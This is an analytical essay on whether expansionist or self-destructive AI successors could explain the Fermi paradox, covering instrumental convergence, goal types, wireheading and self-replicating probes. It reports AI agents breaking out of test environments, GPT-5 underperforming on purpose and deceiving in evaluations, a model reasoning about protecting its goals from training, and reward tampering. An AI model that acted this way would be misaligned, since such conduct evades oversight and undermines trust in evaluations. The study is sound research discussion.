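He also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many things, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire advanced technology would only delay the milk. The convergence argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* finds two leading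 accounts inadequate.

Gallow concludes that these biases do not by themselves show that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence, and he calls for more empirical work on what AI systems will want. His results also don't support AI as an explanation for the silence. He proves that if Sia chooses once between *n* actions, and may care about the choice itself as well as its results, each action has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the one she prefers. If she has four options and one is to fill the galaxy with probes, that option has at least a 12.5 per cent chance. If a thousand such AIs chose independently, the chance that none sent out probes would be at most 0.875¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁸. The guarantee weakens as the number of options grows, and with 21 options it is only about one in a million, but nothing in Gallow's argument suggests that all the AIs would choose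 not to send probes.

The best defense of convergence comes from *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which defines power as the range of outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option leaves open everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the first. Survival is often such an option, because a surviving agent can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close off others, and the paper proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what such agents would choose. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal mainly wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants the power to bring about a few rare successes.

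The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents in that position would find power tempting, unless their prospects without it were already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. A successor AI that had removed its makers and had no rivals within many light years would be about as close to that position as any agent could get. Whether it expanded would then depend on how easily it could satisfy its goals at home.

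Both sides reason about goals drawn at random, while real AI systems get theirs from training. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds, but a model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of what agents will do on a long task. In August 2026 researchers from the evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated an incident in which more than 1,200 AI agents were working on test problems with no legitimate solution. Hundreds of them broke out of their test environment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that they had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful, rather than for a specific purpose. The incident is good evidence that trained agents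 can seek resources nobody told them to seek, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would do over thousands of years or after finishing its task.

### What different goals imply

The paperclip maximiser's goal has no upper limit, no deadline and no preferred location. Changing any of these changes how much the AI has to gain from other stars.

| Goal | Example | Reason to leave home | What could keep it at home |
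|---|---|---|---|
| As much of something as possible | Paperclips | Every star provides more material and energy | Distant stars cost more to reach than they yield |
| A fixed amount | Exactly one million paperclips | Greater certainty of having succeeded | A small cost for using resources, or a rule for when to stop |
| The condition of one place | An island with unspoilt beaches | Threats from outside, including the ageing of its own star | Defences near home are enough |
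| A goal that counts later events for less | Paperclips, discounted by 0.1 per cent a year | Nearby stars pay off soon enough | A discount so steep that even the nearest star is too far away |
| Its own reward signal | A counter held at its maximum | Energy and protection for the counter | It cares only about the present reading, or tampering leaves it unable to act |
| Preservation | A library or a species | Copies elsewhere would survive a disaster at home | A few outposts are enough |
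| Curiosity | Learning as much as possible | Most of what there is to study is elsewhere | Telescopes are enough, or it wants to leave what it studies undisturbed |
| A mixture | Paperclips, promises to its makers and a liking for quiet | Its most expansive goal, if the others allow it | One goal that rules out expansion |

Even a modest goal with a fixed target could lead an AI to seek resources endlessly. Suppose an AI assigns a value of 1 to having made exactly one million paperclips and 0 to every other outcome. After making and counting them, it is 99.9999 per cent sure that it has succeeded. If nothing else matters to it, any reduction in the remaining one-in-a-million chance of a miscount is worth any effort. It might build better sensors, add computers to check its reasoning, and defend the pile against anyone who might remove a paperclip.

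The argument fails if acquiring resources has even a tiny downside for the AI. Suppose that the materials of another star would cut the remaining doubt from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹³. The gain would be 9 × 10⁻¹³ of the value of success, so a downside of one trillionth of that value would keep the AI at home. The argument also fails if the AI is instructed to stop once it is 99.9 per cent sure.

Even if expansion carried no penalty and the AI had no stopping rule, expanding might not make success more certain. A faulty probe that made one extra paperclip would cause the AI to miss its target, so sending out probes could increase the doubt they were meant to reduce. Acquiring more matter also does not reduce some doubts, such as whether the AI has misunderstood the word "paperclip". An AI with a fixed target is therefore likely to want a good deal of security near home, but its reason to cross the galaxy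 depends on assumptions that may not hold.

**Discounting.** An AI that discounts the future by 0.1 per cent a year gives an event 10,000 years away a weight of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000045. It would give up one paperclip now only for more than about 22,000 then. This weakens its reason to expand, but the growing number of stars within reach partly offsets the discount. If there are 10,000 stars within 100 light years, as Ivliev assumes, there are about 10 million within 1,000 light years at the same density. An AI spreading at a tenth of the speed of light would reach that distance in 10,000 years. At a weight of 0.000045, those 10 million stars are worth as much to it as about 450 stars today.

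The earlier arrivals count for more. At this speed and density, the AI has reached about 10⁻⁵*t*³ stars after *t* years. If each star is as valuable as the home star from the moment the AI arrives, and the AI discounts at a rate *r*, then in units of the home star the whole expansion is worth

∫ 3 × 10⁻⁵ *t*² e⁻ʳᵗ d*t* = 6 × 10⁻⁵ / *r*³.

This comes to 60,000 home stars at 0.1 per cent a year, and 60 at 1 per cent. The rate has to rise to about 4 per cent a year before everything the AI could reach is worth no more than the one star it already has, and even that might be worth the resources needed for a few probes.

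The AI also doesn't have to care about the distant future to fill the galaxy. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away, which would take 42 years to reach at a tenth of the speed of light. Discounting at 0.1 per cent a year takes only about 4 per cent off the value of arriving. A colony there would face the same kind of choice about the next star, so the AI's descendants could cross the galaxy over a million years without any of them giving weight to what would happen at the end. A discount rate would prevent this only if it were high enough to make a single journey pointless. At 50 per cent a year, a star 42 years away is worth about two ten-trillionths of its undiscounted value.

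Some trained systems might be too short-sighted to spread through the galaxy, because training usually discounts future rewards by the step rather than by the year. If an AI takes one step a second and values each step at 0.999 times the one before, an event 12 minutes away is worth less than half as much to it as the same event now. An AI whose final goal really included this discount would never build a starship for the sake of what it might find. But this would explain the silence only if nearly every successor AI were this short-sighted, and such an AI might struggle to plan the overthrow of its makers.

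**Reward and preservation.** An AI that wants a high reward signal now might set the signal to its maximum and then lose interest in everything else, which could leave it unable to maintain itself. If it instead wants a high total reward over all time, it has a reason to protect its hardware and secure energy that will outlast its star. Designers may not know which of these goals training has produced.

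The goal of preservation gives an AI a reason to spread, but usually not very far. Suppose each outpost independently has a one in a thousand chance of being destroyed over some long period. With ten outposts, the chance of losing them all is 10⁻³⁰, and an eleventh would add almost no safety. The risks are no longer independent if the outposts share a design fault or an enemy can attack them all. More copies would not fix the fault, though greater distance might help against the enemy.

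**Mixed goals.** An AI trained on many tasks probably wouldn't have one simple goal. If gains in one goal can make up for losses in another, even a slight wish for more paperclips could be enough to send it to other stars, since its other goals might be fully satisfied at home and give it no better use for distant matter. But some goals work as prohibitions, like Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank. An AI that had promised never to leave its solar system, and would not break a promise for any number of paperclips, would stay. Such prohibitions could explain the Fermi paradox only if nearly all AIs had one.

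### The case for an AI that stays at home

Walton's *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes Rees and Livio's view that the evolution of machines "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all", because it will not involve natural selection. Walton, an earth scientist, replies that natural selection applies to anything that copies itself with inherited differences that affect which copies do best. Software can meet these conditions. An AI spread across many light years couldn't keep all its copies identical, because signals take years to travel between them and each copy has to adapt to local materials. Copies that spread more readily would become more common.

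This is a good argument about what happens after an AI starts to spread, but it does not show that one would start. A single AI that never made copies would face no such selection, and Walton accepts that an AI determined to avoid evolution would have to stay at home. Rees and Livio may therefore be right that some machines would have no urge to expand. But their explanation works only if almost all AIs lack that urge, including the many rival AIs that one civilisation might build.

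*Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?* describes two reasons the mathematician Daniel Vallstrom gives for why AIs might have similar motives. First, he thinks that morality began as a solution to problems of cooperation, and that evolving AIs would face the same pressures as living things. Second, he argues that extra material resources bring diminishing benefits, so an advanced society might have no incentive to colonise a whole galaxy. He adds that evolution does not always favour rapid reproduction, and points to falling human birth rates.

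Cooperative AIs would be more likely to trade than fight, but they could still settle empty systems together. Diminishing returns are a more promising reason for AIs not to spread. They would apply to any AI whose goals are easily satisfied, but not to one that values its billionth paperclip as much as its first. Even an easily satisfied AI would stop spreading only when another system was worth less to it than the resources needed to reach it, which could be very small. Universe Today reports Ivliev's estimate that sending a 10-kilogram probe to another star at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules. The Earth receives that much sunlight in about a quarter of a millisecond. Equipment and losses would raise the total, but it would still be a tiny share of the energy used by an AI running a planet's industry.

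A better reason for an AI to hold back may be the risk from its own copies. A colony far from home could change its goals and return as a rival, and the AI might judge that no amount of extra matter was worth the danger. But it would have to weigh that against the danger of leaving the galaxy to somebody else's AI.

Vallstrom also suggests that advanced AIs might prepare for the distant future by gathering galaxies into larger clusters or influencing how stars form. He presents this as a prediction that astronomers could one day test. It is in tension with his explanation of the silence, because rearranging galaxies would be a far larger undertaking than settling them.

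According to Universe Today, Popov expects a rational AI to drop prestige, romance and conquest as motives. This is plausible if a civilisation wanted prestige only as a means to something else, or if its AI never came to want it. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, rationality alone does not remove a final goal, so a perfectly rational AI could still pursue prestige for its own sake. Even an AI that had dropped all three motives might still want materials, knowledge or insurance against disaster.

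Walton also doubts that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would then stay at home. Takeovers could select for AIs with expansive goals. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 AIs have expansive goals and half of these remove their makers, while only one in twenty of the 600 with modest goals does so. That would leave 200 expansive successors and 30 modest ones, so 87 per cent of the AIs that took over would have expansive goals, compared with 40 per cent of all AIs.

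The 30 modest successors are possible. An AI might kill its makers to stop them from switching off its reward signal, or from spoiling the one island it cares about, and then have no further ambitions. A civilisation could also hand over power willingly or die out for other reasons, in which case the test would not apply. But as Walton says in the discussion below his post, AIs that killed their makers would have to destroy themselves or decide not to expand "every single time".

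A decision to stay at home would also have to last. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to protect its final goals, so an AI that wanted to stay at home would tend to keep wanting to. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an AI could change from wanting to stay to wanting to leave without making any mistake in its reasoning. If the chance of such a change were one in a million each year, half of the AIs that stayed at home would have come to want to expand within about 700,000 years, and practically all of them within 100 million. Some might later change back, but they could already have launched probes they couldn't recall.

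## Whether AI systems would break down before they spread

An AI that aims to leave home could break down before it does, just as one that aims to stay could lose that goal and leave. Such breakdowns would explain the silence only if they happened to nearly every successor AI before it sent out a working probe. An AI might destroy its makers' civilisation while it still depended on them, and so destroy itself. Or it might outlive them and then fail because of a fault in its own goals.

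### When makers and machines end together

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, assumes that technical civilisations arise elsewhere in the galaxy and that they all develop AI early on. He argues that AI improves much faster than space travel because better AI mostly takes data and computing power, whereas settlers on other planets have to overcome limits on energy and materials and survive in harsh places. He thinks superhuman AI could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries. Until then, a single disaster on the home planet could end the civilisation. If that nearly always happens, a civilisation is detectable by radio for only about 100 to 200 years.

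Garrett puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. He takes the factors for stars and planets to multiply to about 0.1 a year. For life, intelligence and technology he uses another 0.1, which he describes as highly optimistic. The number of civilisations transmitting at any one time is then

*N* ≈ 0.01 × *L*,

where *L* is the lifetime in years. With *L* between 100 and 200, *N* is 1 or 2. Radio telescopes see only a small patch of the sky at once, so they would probably miss so few. In The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, Garrett shortens the lifetime to perhaps less than 100 years. He counts from 1960, when humans could first send and receive signals between the stars, to 2040, his estimate for the arrival of superintelligence.

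Garrett describes two kinds of disaster, and the AI dies in only one of them. In the first, rival powers hand their weapons over to AI before it becomes superintelligent, and a conflict escalates into a nuclear war that destroys the AI along with its makers. In the second, a superintelligence that no longer needs its makers kills them, for instance with an engineered virus. Garrett gives no reason why this second AI would then stop working. He says that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. Since astronomers see no civilisations on that scale, he concludes that they must be extremely rare or nonexistent, and he treats this as further evidence for a filter. This reasoning is circular, because it infers that the AIs fail from the same absence that their failure was supposed to explain. One commenter at Centauri Dreams found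 it illogical that Garrett's AI would help with space technology yet never explore space itself.

Garrett's use of the Drake equation hides this problem because his *L* includes only the makers' lifetime. His figures imply that a new civilisation appears somewhere in the galaxy about once a century, or 50 million over the past five billion years. If one in a million of them leaves behind an AI that lasts a billion years, the average lifetime rises by 1,000 years and *N* rises from 1 or 2 to 11 or 12, even if none of those AIs ever leaves its own solar system. Garrett also mentions that biologists put the factors for life and intelligence many orders of magnitude lower than he does. If those factors multiply to one in a billion instead of one in ten, *N* stays below one even when civilisations last a billion years, and AI is not needed to explain the Fermi paradox.

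War therefore supports Garrett's argument better than superintelligence does. The war has to happen while AI is strong enough to end a civilisation but still depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Ivliev accepts that this period is dangerous, but he finds it hard to explain why a civilisation whose AI and industry can run without people would not send out at least a few quiet probes or archives.

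Suppose the dangerous period lasts 50 years. If the chance of a fatal war is 10 per cent each year, about 260,000 of the 50 million civilisations survive. For fewer than one to survive on average, the chance has to be about 30 per cent a year in every civilisation. The war also has to kill everybody, because a few thousand survivors could rebuild within a few thousand years and try again.

Garrett hopes that settlements on other planets would protect a civilisation, and he suggests using them to test AI in isolation. They would certainly help against a nuclear war at home, but they might not help against a superintelligence, which, as another commenter at Centauri Dreams pointed out, could reach the colonies before the colonists did. An AI that can follow its makers to other planets has already begun to spread, so most of the disasters that colonies could not survive would leave something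 for us to see.

In June 2026 the researcher Gavin Leech sketched AI disasters after which nothing would spread through space, and Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg disagreed with him. Such a disaster might happen if, for example, an AI could design a plague but not run a power station. It is much harder to explain why 50 million civilisations would all end this way than to imagine one doing so.

In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, written for American intelligence analysts, Bailey (2023) reaches AI by ruling out other threats. He cites a 2019 estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year, and probably less than 1 in 87,000. He rules out climate change because it is slow enough for us to respond to. He thinks nuclear weapons are an unlikely filter because they are hard to build and humanity has survived them so far. He considers technologies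 that are harder to control, above all AI, to be likelier filters.

The figure for extinction from natural causes rules out less than Bailey suggests. At a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, a species would have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting a million years. The figure also doesn't measure how hard it is for intelligent life to arise. Bailey thinks life should be common because Earth is probably a typical planet of its kind, but the observer selection effect undermines that inference.

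The AI in Bailey's account also survives. He compares it to the modern humans who replaced the Neanderthals, and suggests that AIs from elsewhere may be moving through the cosmos, killing any biological rivals that reveal themselves. His explanation therefore depends on AIs that we cannot see, and gives no reason to think that AIs break down.

In Dougan's account, the machines stop because their makers slowly die out. The world's fertility rate fell from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and about 2.1 keeps a population steady. If the rate eventually settles at 1.35, his model projects about 10 million people by the mid-26th century and 10,000 around the year 3000. If it settles at 0.6, the population falls to 10,000 by 2434. To support his claim that machines will never be more than tools, Dougan notes that we see no conscious machines elsewhere, so he too relies on the silence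 he is trying to explain.

A slow decline of their makers also seems particularly unlikely to end the machines. A civilisation running out of workers would have centuries to automate its mines, factories and power stations, and a strong reason to do so. By the time the last maker died, the machines might have been running with little help for generations. A single machine with standing instructions to explore could be enough to start an expansion.

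### AIs that outlive their makers and then fail

In *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Raiden (2016) argued that most misaligned AIs may be unstable. Most of the unstable ones would crash or achieve nothing. But developers keep adjusting a design until it works, and along the way they might build an AI that can improve itself enough to become very powerful while its goals are still faulty. It could then destroy both its makers and itself. Raiden cites humans as evidence that such a flawed system could become powerful.

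An AI that learns from rewards may find a way to set its own reward. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s that rewarded rats by stimulating their brains with electricity. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a simple example in which an agent moves around a grid and earns rewards by following the rules. One tile lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as about 10¹⁶, which is more than it could ever earn by following the rules. An agent built only to maximize reward would therefore do best by going to that tile.

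Real language models do something similar on a small scale. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, that graded their own work. When the grades determined their reward, the models gave themselves much higher grades without becoming more accurate, especially on ambiguous tasks such as writing summaries.

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* works out what a highly capable agent would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite whatever its senses report. Rewards in their model run from 0 to 1. An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will start using it by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. Agents that want to make a certain observation, or to predict their next one, will also use the box. Only an agent that wants to learn about the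 world avoids constant use, because the observations it creates for itself teach it nothing about the world outside.

An AI that has given itself the maximum reward may still act to protect itself, so it would not necessarily be harmless or silent. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that has fixed its reward at 1 in an environment that can damage its program. The agent can lose that reward only by losing its program, so under their assumptions it should act exactly like an agent that wants only to survive.

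Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced AI might well come to want the reward itself. If we send it a reward whenever something in the world satisfies us, it may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied us, and nothing it observes can prove it wrong. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in The Conversation, gives the example of a box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, which an AI sees through a camera. By putting a piece of paper between the box and the camera, the AI learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees, not on what the box displays. It could then show the camera a 1 forever, but it would still want all the energy it could get to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people.

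An AI that guarded its reward in this way would be active but might still stay at home. Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments an agent that wants only to survive will stop exploring. Once it has enough reason to think an action would delete its program, it never tries that action again, so it never learns whether the danger has passed. An AI that came to see launching probes as such an action would stay where it was. But an AI whose star was ageing would have at least as much reason to fear staying.

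**A goal that loses its meaning.** Designers could try to prevent wireheading by giving an AI a goal about the world rather than about its own inputs, as *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends. An AI whose goal is to make real paperclips gains nothing by making its sensors report paperclips that are not there. But its goal now depends on how it understands the world. If that understanding changes, the goal may lose its meaning, which de Blanc (2011) calls an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

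In his example, an AI whose model of the world uses only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The AI then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. It can't plan again until it works out which states of the world meet its goal.

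An AI that wanted to fill the galaxy could have similar trouble with time. Suppose its goal is to have as many paperclips as possible exist at the same moment. According to relativity, observers moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. If their speeds differ by a tenth of the speed of light, they can disagree by about 10,000 years on the time between events on opposite sides of the galaxy. The AI would have to choose which observer's measure of time to use before its goal had a definite meaning.

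De Blanc proposes translating the old goal into the new model. The AI matches the states of the two models so that each model predicts the other's observations, and the results of the AI's actions, as closely as possible. He tested this on a simulated agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent's first model of the corridor has four squares, and its new model has five. The best match that a simple search found paired the ends of the two corridors and divided the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle ones. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end and nowhere else.

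He admits that the method is makeshift and takes too much computing for large models. But he notes that people also go through ontological crises, and they kept heating their houses when physicists changed their minds about atoms. An AI could likewise keep using its old model wherever that model still predicted well. If it had learned physics from its makers, it would already have adjusted to whatever they knew, so only a discovery beyond their science could cause a new crisis. Such crises could explain the silence only if nearly every AI had one after defeating its makers but before launching a probe, and never recovered.

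An AI might damage its goals by rewriting its own program. Suppose each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious fault. After ten rewrites, 99 per cent of such AIs are still sound. If the chance doubles with every rewrite from the same starting point, only 28 per cent are sound after ten, and none survives the eleventh. If it halves every time, 99.8 per cent never develop a fault. Raiden expects something like the doubling, with an unstable AI becoming less stable each time it changes itself. The halving seems more likely for an AI that is good at finding and repairing its own mistakes.

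A large change in an AI's goals would not necessarily stop it from spreading. If its goal changed from making paperclips to making staples, it would still have a use for metal from other star systems. A change in goals helps explain the Fermi paradox only if it makes the AI unable to act or removes any reason to spread.

An AI with contradictory goals could waste its energy going in circles. For example, an AI that prefers paperclips to staples, staples to pins, and pins to paperclips would spend energy turning pins into staples, staples into paperclips, and paperclips back into pins, and then want to start again. If each round uses 1 per cent of its remaining energy, it has 37 per cent left after 100 rounds. An AI could ruin itself this way, but only if it never noticed the pattern or could do nothing about it. A shortage of energy would also give it a reason to look for more elsewhere.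 Inconsistent preferences don't rule out spaceflight either, since people often have them and have reached the Moon.

A large AI might break down because its parts have conflicting goals. If one part is rewarded for saving electricity and another for making computer chips, each might keep undoing the other's work. At worst they might fight, like the military systems in Garrett's account, and wreck the power stations they both need. But most fights leave a winner, and a losing part would have a strong reason to send a copy of itself somewhere safe. Distant copies may also come into conflict after an AI has spread, but that would be too late to explain why we see nothing.

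### Probes launched before the crash

In the comments on Raiden's post, Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, objected that an AI might launch self-replicating probes before it crashed. The probes would not need to evolve or think about their goals, so no philosophical crisis could stop them, and they would keep spreading after the AI had failed. He argued that if many AIs have crashed, at least one must have launched such probes first.

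Raiden gave three answers:

- Most AIs would have no use for simple probes, because they would lead the expansion themselves.
- An AI would probably get hold of technologies capable of destroying it long before it could build a self-replicating probe.
- Any probe able to colonise the universe would need enough intelligence to risk failing in the same way as its parent.

An AI that expected to last might see no need for simple probes, but one that knew it was unstable would have good reason to launch them early. The order in which technologies arrive matters more. If self-replicating probes are very hard to build, many unstable AIs could destroy themselves first. But an AI that has got rid of its makers has to run mines, factories and power stations without them, and machines that can do that have many of the abilities a self-replicating probe needs.

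*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* states, as Raiden does, that such probes would need AI to work well. But a machine can find ore and steer a spacecraft without being able to rewrite its own goals. A probe could run the same fixed program in every solar system it reached. It might cope badly with surprises, but bacteria have spread over the whole Earth without understanding anything. Turchin imagined tiny robots that could copy themselves in space but had no means of travelling between stars. He guessed that they would drift from comet to comet and fill the galaxy in about a billion years.

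Raiden added that a probe would have to get away before its parent AI crashed and destroyed it too. A probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would be more than three times as far from the Sun as Neptune within two months. An AI that lasted even a year after learning to build such probes would have plenty of time to get one away.

Turchin thought it implausible that 100,000 AIs would all fail before launching a probe, while Raiden would not have been very surprised. If the AIs fail independently, each must have at most about a 7 in a million chance of launching a probe for there to be at least even odds that none does. Raiden suggested that the failures might not be independent, because unstable AIs of different designs could converge on similar behaviour and always crash before launching. A fatal flaw shared by all minds that rewrite themselves would explain the silence, however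 many such minds had existed, but nobody has found one. Wireheading, ontological crises and contradictory goals are not good candidates, because whether an AI suffers from them depends on its design.

Turchin also pointed out that an AI can fail without killing everyone. Its makers might recover, and a single such species could settle the galaxy.

The economist James Miller, commenting on the same post, doubted that a danger so widely feared could be the filter. He reasoned that other species might fear AI too, and that some might decide not to build it. He imagined a planet under a single ruler who lives for 1,000 years and can ban any technology. The filter has to stop that civilisation as well, so Miller thought the filter was more likely to be something that most industrial species do and nobody fears. Raiden replied that there could be a complicated and persuasive proof that AI is safe,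 containing a mistake that most researchers would miss.

### Whether capable AIs protect their goals

If Omohundro and Bostrom are right that a capable AI would protect its goals, an AI whose goal was to make paperclips would carefully test a new version of itself before switching to it.

The argument that an AI would protect its goals is a good reply to the worry about careless rewriting, but it works less well for the other faults. An AI that wants reward does not change its goal by seizing the reward, so protecting the goal would not prevent this. An AI in an ontological crisis may want to keep its goal but not know what the goal now refers to. An AI with contradictory goals can protect them and still waste its energy.

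Overthrowing a civilisation would also be some evidence of an AI's stability, because an AI that worked towards this in secret for years and won would have shown that it could hold on to a goal for that long. The evidence would be weaker if the AI won quickly or by luck. Raiden's comparison with humans shows that a flawed mind can become powerful, but it also suggests that such a mind can build spacecraft.

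Some evidence suggests that today's models try to protect their goals. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes records of standard tests for the safety organisation Apollo Research. In these records, GLM-5.3, a language model from the company Z.ai, sometimes reasoned without prompting about how its actions might affect its future training, for example that a misaligned action might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. In these cases it seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. But a model could protect misaligned goals in the same way, by behaving well until its training was over.

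Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of the model's attempts to earn reward during training. The reasoning appeared in about one or two of every thousand runs, according to a statement from Apollo that thezvi quotes in *Misaligned!*.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* had reported related behaviour in 2025. GPT-5 sometimes did badly on a test on purpose to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions also strongly influenced how often it was deceptive. A model that defends a goal given in its instructions may defend a different one when the instructions change, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom have in mind a lasting attachment to a goal.

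Developers may try to train models not to protect their goals from change. thezvi argues that a model should not resist changes its developers intend, because otherwise it could lock in bad goals. If this training worked, AIs might have weaker defences against goal drift than Bostrom expects. But the training would probably have failed on any AI that went on to overthrow its makers.

The evidence on whether a model's values stay the same is less direct. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four leading models matching problems as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out. The same model often showed very different values in the two forms. This is a difference between situations rather than a change over time, but if an AI's values depend so much on its situation, they might also be different once it had no makers left to answer to.

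Models may also behave differently when nobody is testing them. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. None of these experiments involves a system that has run its own industry and rewritten itself for centuries, which is when most of the failures described here would matter.

Even much better experiments would not rule out exceptions. Suppose researchers built 1,000 typical successor AIs in isolation, and every one broke down before it could launch a probe. They could then say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 0.3 per cent of such AIs would launch one. If 100,000 civilisations each had such an AI, up to about 300 of the AIs could still send out probes.

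## How fast machines could spread, and how few it would take

Those few hundred AIs would break the silence only if their probes could travel to other stars and build more probes there. Nobody has built such a probe yet, but engineers have sketched designs since at least 1980, and astronomers have calculated how quickly the probes could fill a galaxy, or even the universe.

### How a self-replicating probe would work

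A machine that copies itself must also copy its own building instructions, or the new machine could not reproduce. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes how the mathematician John von Neumann solved this problem. The machine carries a coded description of itself. It follows the description to build a second machine, then copies the description and attaches the copy to the new machine.

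Freitas also sketched a probe called REPRO. Its design follows Daedalus, an uncrewed starship that members of the British Interplanetary Society had designed in the 1970s. A trip to Barnard's star, about six light years away, would go like this:

1. REPRO fires its engine for 4 years, reaches 12 per cent of the speed of light and coasts for 43 years.
2. It drops the empty first stage, turns round and brakes for about 4 years.
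3. It goes into orbit around a moon of a giant planet like Jupiter and lands a 443-tonne package on the surface.
4. Over the next 500 years, the package builds an automated factory.
5. The factory produces a new REPRO every 500 years, with fuel that balloons collect from the giant planet's atmosphere.

A probe that stops at its target needs far more fuel than one that flies past. Daedalus, which would fly past, weighs about 54,500 tonnes with its fuel. REPRO weighs 10.7 million tonnes, mostly because it has to carry fuel for braking and more fuel to get that braking fuel up to speed.

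Machines have several advantages over living settlers. *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975) considers how people could survive an 88-year trip to Sirius, and suggests drugs, freezing or ships on which several generations would live and die. A machine can switch most of itself off. It also doesn't need a planet with suitable air and temperatures. In passages collected by the website Quotewise, Tipler notes that nearly every star should have asteroids or comets, and that some asteroids are largely nickel and iron while others are rich in hydrocarbons.

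If a civilisation consists of software, as a successor AI would from the start, its explorers and settlers can travel on the same ship. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, argues that such a civilisation could settle the galaxy about as fast as its probes could explore it.

### How long it takes to cross the galaxy

Hart got his crossing time of 650,000 years by assuming that ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years, and that the colonies there launch their own ships without pausing. If each colony waited as long as the last voyage had taken before launching its own ships, the time would roughly double. Hart calculated that a ship would need about nine times its own weight in fusion fuel to reach a tenth of the speed of light and stop again.

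These times also let Hart answer the suggestion that aliens are on their way but haven't reached us yet. He allowed a generous 2 million years for crossing the galaxy, which is about 5,000 times older than that. If aliens were still on their way, the first species able and willing to travel between stars would have taken about 5,000 crossing times to appear, and we would have followed less than one crossing time later. Hart thought this too great a coincidence.

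Hart mentioned robots in only one sentence, according to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016). Tipler based his argument on them. He assumed a self-copying machine about as intelligent as a human, and rockets no better than those of his own time. To cross 100,000 light years in the 300 million years he estimated, the machines would have to spread at an average of 100 kilometres a second, about six times the speed of the Voyager 1 spacecraft. Even at speeds like Voyager's, probes could reach every star in the galaxy within 2 billion years, according to a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026).

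The speed of the frontier depends on the length of each hop *d*, the speed of travel *v* and the time *T* that a probe takes to make its first copy after landing:

wave speed = *d* / (*d*/*v* + *T*).

Freitas's probe would take about 1,000 years to build its first copy. If probes travel 10 light years per hop at a tenth of the speed of light, each hop takes 100 years of travel and 1,000 years of building. Crossing 100,000 light years takes 10,000 hops, or 11 million years.

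| Hop | Speed of travel | Time to make a copy | Time to cross 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 10% of light speed | 1,000 years | 11 million years |
| 10 light years | 20% of light speed | 1,000 years | 10.5 million years |
| 10 light years | 1% of light speed | 1,000 years | 20 million years |
| 100 light years | 10% of light speed | 1,000 years | 2 million years |
| 10 light years | 10% of light speed | 100,000 years | 1 billion years |

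When probes spend most of their time copying themselves, faster engines make little difference, but longer hops help a lot. The number of probes is not a limit either, because 37 doublings turn one probe into enough for every star in a galaxy of 100 billion. At one doubling every 1,100 years, that takes about 40,000 years. Nearly all the remaining time is spent covering the distance. Even the slowest case in the table takes about a tenth of the age of the galaxy.

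### Eternity in six hours

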